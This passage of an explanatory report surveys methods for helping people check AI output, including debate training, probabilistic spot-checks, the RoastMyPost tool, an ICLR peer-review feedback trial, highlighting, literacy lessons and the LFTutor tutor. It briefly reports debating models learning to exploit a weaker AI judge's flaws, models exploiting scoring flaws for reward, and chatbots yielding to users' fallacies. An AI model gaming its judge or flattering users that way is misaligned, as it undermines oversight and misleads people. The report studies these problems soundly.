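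Forethought also suggests training models through self-play, in which they improve by competing with one another, if we can find forms of it that we have reason to believe will lead towards the truth. Debate is a candidate, though its success still depends on the judge. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts to train models with debate. In one, training with a weaker AI as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, models trained with debate were less prone to earning rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring than models given ordinary training on AI feedback.

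Zhang and colleagues propose a different solution, in which a person accepts an AI's claim only after it passes enough small checks that the person carries out. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 20 of its requirements, but one is broken. Checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of revealing the error. A good critic could point to the broken requirement directly, but the random check works even if every AI involved is dishonest. Some mathematical claims allow much stronger checks. A standard random test exposes a wrong answer to a matrix multiplication at least half of the time, so a wrong answer has at most about a 3% chance of passing five such tests.

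Zhang and colleagues prove that the method limits how often people accept false claims. The proof requires someone to supply the chance that each check misses a false claim and the chance that the person makes a mistake. They tested the method only in simulations where AI models played both parts. The method suits schedules and calculations, but nobody knows how to work out those chances for the claim that a speed limit caused a fall in deaths, or that a street is safe if people feel secure there.

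## Do these tools help in everyday use?

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged questions that researchers had prepared. A council that adopted a checking assistant would use it for months on its own documents, and its staff could ignore it. Suppose an officer can run AI-written reports through the assistant before councillors see them. The officer might use it every week without improving the reports, because most of its flags are trivial. Or the reports might improve while the officer accepts each correction and learns nothing. The council would therefore need to check separately whether the officer uses the tool, whether the reports contain fewer mistakes, and whether the officer has become better at spotting a missing premise without help.

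It is easier to count how often people use these tools than to show that their work gets better. For example, comments from OpenAI's code reviewer led engineers to change their code, but that doesn't show whether the changes improved it. The main chatbots also have modes that ask students questions and lead them through a problem step by step. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (Tian, Amin and Yin, 2026) lists OpenAI's study mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude for Education. The availability of these modes doesn't show whether the people who use them get better at judging an AI's answers.

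### RoastMyPost

RoastMyPost is a free public tool for checking blog posts and similar documents. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a research organisation, released it as an experiment. Users choose which checks to run, and the tool attaches comments to the passages it questions. Besides checking spelling and grammar, it offers these:

| Check | How it works | Weaknesses, according to QURI |
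|---|---|---|
| Facts | Looks a claim up with Perplexity, an AI search service, and then judges it | Sees little context; covers only some of the claims in a post |
| Fallacies | Uses a language model and a list of error types, then filters the results | Too critical; doesn't search the web |
| Mathematics | Tries an ordinary calculation program first and a language model second | Handles mainly simple arithmetic |
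| Links | Tests whether each web address exists, without using AI | Ignores what is on the page; many sites block the test |
| Forecasts | Compares the author's percentage for a future event with an AI forecast | Handles only yes-or-no events with a stated percentage |

If the council's AI had linked its claim about Millbrook to a page on parking fines, the link would have passed the link check. The fact check might have found the town's table and caught the wrong number of deaths. Only the fallacy check looks for problems such as the missing premise about other causes, and users complained about that check most.

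The tool splits a document into chunks and checks them separately, many at once. A final step, which uses the whole document, then deletes many of the resulting comments and writes a summary. This is fast and fairly cheap, but a chunk may lack the context needed to check it. One user reported that the fallacy check flagged the introduction for leaping to conclusions, although the second half of the post gave the reasons. Another found that the tool had marked the post's main claim as false, based on the arguments the post was written to rebut. The fact check also treated part of a fictional scenario as the author's own beliefs. For the same user, the fallacy check wrongly flagged two AI models as nonexistent, probably because they were newer than its training data.

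QURI's developer said it is hard to make the tool flag the important errors without flagging too much else, and chose to show too many problems for now. That choice rests on an assumption that extra flags do less harm than missed errors. OpenAI made the opposite choice for its code reviewer. QURI calls its tool's rate of false alarms significant, without giving a figure, and recommends the tool for people who understand the limits of current models. It advises them to treat the results as possible errors for a person to review, not as a public verdict on a document.

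Users' experiences varied. One author got two real corrections, one to a misstatement about how language models work and one to an extra "the". A second praised the spelling check but found giving the post to Claude more useful overall. A third clicked through many of the flags and saw almost none that called for a change. Others liked the tool, including one who planned to run every future post through it. These are comments from volunteers, so they illustrate what can go wrong but not how often it does.

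Most of these users were checking their own writing, which makes false alarms easier to tolerate. An author knows what a sentence was supposed to mean and can dismiss a misreading in seconds. One user found the misreadings useful as a sign of what other readers might misunderstand. A councillor checking an AI's report lacks the author's knowledge and might have to look up every flag. Erring toward too many flags could therefore be reasonable for authors but bad for readers, whom QURI also hopes to serve.

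### Feedback for 20,000 peer reviews

Much better evidence comes from scientific peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). They randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none of each paper's reviews for AI feedback in the first group, half in the second and all in the third. This gave them 22,467 selected reviews and 22,364 others to compare them with.

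About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system compared it with the paper and posted private comments. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted the comments, and other copies merged them, removed mistakes and petty complaints, and standardized the format. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that made no constructive suggestion or only repeated the review. Reviewers could ignore the comments. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

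Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of those in the comparison group. The 26.6% excludes 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers had revised none of those, the share for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, more than twice that of the comparison group. The feedback clearly caused people to revise, but another copy of Claude estimated that reviewers took up fewer than one in five of the individual suggestions.

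The evidence that the reviews got better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked these from reviews by reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and the paper cites earlier research showing that length easily sways people who assess reviews.

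Reviewers could also improve a review without thinking much about the paper. One reviewer had complained that a method was tested only on classifying images. The AI suggested asking the authors two questions about how the method might work on other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. This made the comment more useful to the authors, but we can't tell whether the reviewer understood the method any better.

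Authors' replies were 6% longer when the AI had been assigned to their reviewer, and reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The trial didn't measure whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. Nearly all the feedback asked reviewers to be more specific. The system rarely told them that they had misunderstood a paper, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the mistake. A reviewer could therefore turn a vague false objection into a detailed one, and that would count as an improvement. The trial also didn't test whether these reviewers wrote better reviews later without the AI.

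A much smaller study also found better written work. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system that divides a decision into parts such as its assumptions, evidence and consequences. The system links each claim to a passage in the user's documents and labels the passage as supporting, neutral or contradicting. Thirteen people each used it to write the reasons for one decision and used ChatGPT 5 Pro for another. Raters who didn't know which tool a person had used gave higher marks to the reasons written with Criticality. This is promising, but people can also write well-organised reasons for a bad decision.

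### Making people slow down

RoastMyPost and the ICLR system offer criticism that people can ignore. Other designs interrupt people when they would normally accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the study by Zana Buçinca and others mentioned earlier, popularized this idea. It borrowed the term "cognitive forcing functions" for features that make people think before they can act on advice, such as requiring them to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. People over-relied on the AI significantly less with these features than with ordinary explanations.

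The study also found that the designs that helped people most were not the ones they liked best, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. If the council made such a feature optional, the officers who most needed it might be the most likely to turn it off.

Researchers from MIT and the consulting company Accenture tried highlighting text as a lighter kind of interruption. They gave 140 of Accenture's research staff 70 hours to produce two company summaries with ChatGPT's help (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*). Some saw plain text, and others saw coloured highlights. Orange marked statements that might be false, blue showed details from the prompt that the AI had left out, and purple marked text that matched the prompt or other sources (Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*).

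People who saw all three colours caught more errors and omissions but took longer. Those who saw only the possible errors and omissions did better than people with plain text, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that this approach can improve accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken. The blue highlights mark omissions, which people rarely notice on their own. But they can reveal only that the AI dropped something the user had already mentioned. If the council's question never mentioned a bypass, its absence from the answer would not be highlighted.

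The groups gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, takes this as a sign that people overestimate their ability to spot errors. It could also mean that the highlights pointed out errors without teaching people to find them. Because Accenture developed the tool and helped test it, an independent replication would be useful.

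**Questions about the user's own reasoning.** Tian and colleagues built an assistant that examines the user's argument without showing its own answer. They tested it by asking people to predict whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Each person made a prediction, selected the facts that supported it, and rated their confidence. The assistant then calculated how adding or removing a fact would change its own confidence in that prediction.

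For example, someone might predict a high price because a house has a large living area. The assistant would ask how much more or less confident the person would be after considering the quality of the kitchen. It would then give its own view and show what past sales records suggested. It could also point to a fact that didn't support the prediction, or to facts that supported a different one. The person could change or keep the prediction at each stage.

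The experiment had 402 participants, some of whom worked without an AI. The table compares those who answered the assistant's questions with those who only saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

| | AI's recommendation | Questions about the user's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 67.0% | 54.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 20.2% | 28.1% |
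| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

People who answered questions repeated fewer of the AI's mistakes but also missed more of its correct answers, and their overall accuracy did not differ reliably from any other group's. The AI was right on about eight houses in ten, so the questions would prevent about 0.25 mistakes per ten houses and cause about 0.63. If people kept behaving the same way, the questions would prevent more mistakes than they caused only with an AI that was right less than about 62% of the time. That threshold is a high estimate, because a person who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still choose another wrong one.

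The comparison also needs care because people in the question group never saw the AI's prediction. When they agreed with its mistakes, some were probably making the same mistake independently. The reduction in agreement with wrong answers appeared only among people who knew something about property, were very familiar with AI, or had a university degree. Some of these differences may be chance because the researchers tested many subgroups, but they suggest that questions may be least helpful to users with the least knowledge.

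Of 102 people who compared the two approaches, 75 preferred a plain recommendation and 22 preferred the questions. Some of those 22 said the questions made them think for themselves, while critics said they got too much information and doubted their own answers. Professionals seem to have similar preferences. When Chang and colleagues interviewed five people who make business decisions, four wanted direct suggestions instead of questions.

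Telling people to be suspicious is easier than giving them a tool, but it may not help. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. Vicente and Matute, however, found that warnings protected people from an AI's biases, so the effect probably depends on the task and on the instructions in the warning. Many users dislike general warnings, which also don't identify the claim to check.

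The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment that deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying people for accuracy raised the share of right answers only from 9% to 16% among those with the AI, while people without it got 27%. People with the AI were also far less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when paid. The result shows how strongly bad AI advice can mislead people, though ordinary users would rarely encounter a model that was wrong so often.

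### Lessons about AI

Training could help people even when no assistant is available. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a lesson on 36 final-year school students in Estonia. Nineteen spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then decided whether to use each of ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematics puzzles. Half of the solutions were wrong.

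Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% for the others. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the students who had read the text also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% for the others, and this difference was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious without making them better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly more about its limitations.

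Students also had to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Across both groups, they rejected a wrong solution 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. Similarly, a councillor who realizes that the AI's claim about Millbrook is wrong would still have to find out how many people died.

Other short lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which brief texts reduced over-reliance, though on simulated AI systems instead of a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports on a longer lesson for younger pupils. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 pupils attended a two-hour workshop before using a chatbot for science tasks, and 40 did not. The workshop covered why models make things up and tend to agree with their users, and taught habits such as asking follow-up questions.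 Trained pupils asked such questions 59% of the time, compared with 28% for untrained pupils, and judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

The workshop may have worked because of its length, or because it taught pupils what to do as well as warning them about problems. The two studies also differed in the pupils' ages and the tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which of these mattered. The gains were modest, and the researchers didn't test whether they lasted.

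*The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a training module for office workers, suggests that whenever an AI criticises someone's work, the user should ask it to quote the exact passage the criticism is based on, then look that passage up. The suggestion follows from a finding by Goulas and colleagues that teachers were especially slow to correct an AI's harsh grades. Checking only in these cases should take less effort than constant suspicion, but nobody has shown that the habit works.

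### Tutoring, and what people keep

A tutor could teach people to notice the logical gaps they usually miss. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called LFTutor. It divides an argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the warrant, which is the assumption that connects them. LFTutor asks for evidence if the student hasn't given any, challenges the warrant if it is doubtful, and offers a rebuttal if the argument is complete but flawed.

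In the researchers' example, a student thinks a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals. LFTutor asks the student for cases where the friend's actions harmed the candidate's own performance. A tool using the same method would ask a Millbrook councillor why anyone should believe the town would otherwise have had 20 deaths again.

An ordinary chatbot makes a poor tutor because it gives in too easily. GPT-4o was tested in simulated debates with a student who defended a fallacy. Another model judged that it kept its position in only 8.7% of conversations when told simply to act as an educator, and in 87.9% when it used LFTutor's method. Twenty people then argued with both versions for five to ten rounds each. They rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5 and the ordinary chatbot's at 3.35. The study didn't test whether they could recognise fallacies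 any better afterwards, so the ratings don't show how much they learned.

Tian and colleagues tested whether people learned from using the AI. People predicted the prices of five houses without help, then ten with the AI, then five more without it. Neither recommendations nor questions significantly improved people's unaided predictions. The session typically lasted 25 minutes, so the result doesn't rule out slower learning. Jain and colleagues' raters, for example, became more accurate with practice, until the assistant no longer helped them.

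*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer study. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with an AI that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had removed the items that the AI got wrong, so its advice was much more reliable than most people would get in practice.

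People's accuracy at telling real news from fake rose by about 21 percentage points during discussions with the AI. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at recognising fake news, while their accuracy on real news hardly changed. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the AI, was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, though this difference could be due to chance.

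People's accuracy at the start of each session showed no sign of rising, which suggests that the AI did not teach them to spot fakes. The evidence that it made them worse is less convincing. Tiredness could explain some of the drop after the discussions, and the last session may have had harder items. Above all, the study had no group that judged news for four weeks without an AI, so nobody knows how much such people would have improved or declined.

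In the conversations, people whose AI asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes alone, while those whose AI gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. This might mean that guiding questions teach people more. But the AI was told to argue with people who misjudged an item and support those who judged it correctly, so people who were already bad at spotting fakes would have heard more answers and arguments, even if these did them no harm. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign questions or answers at random and test people again weeks later without the AI.
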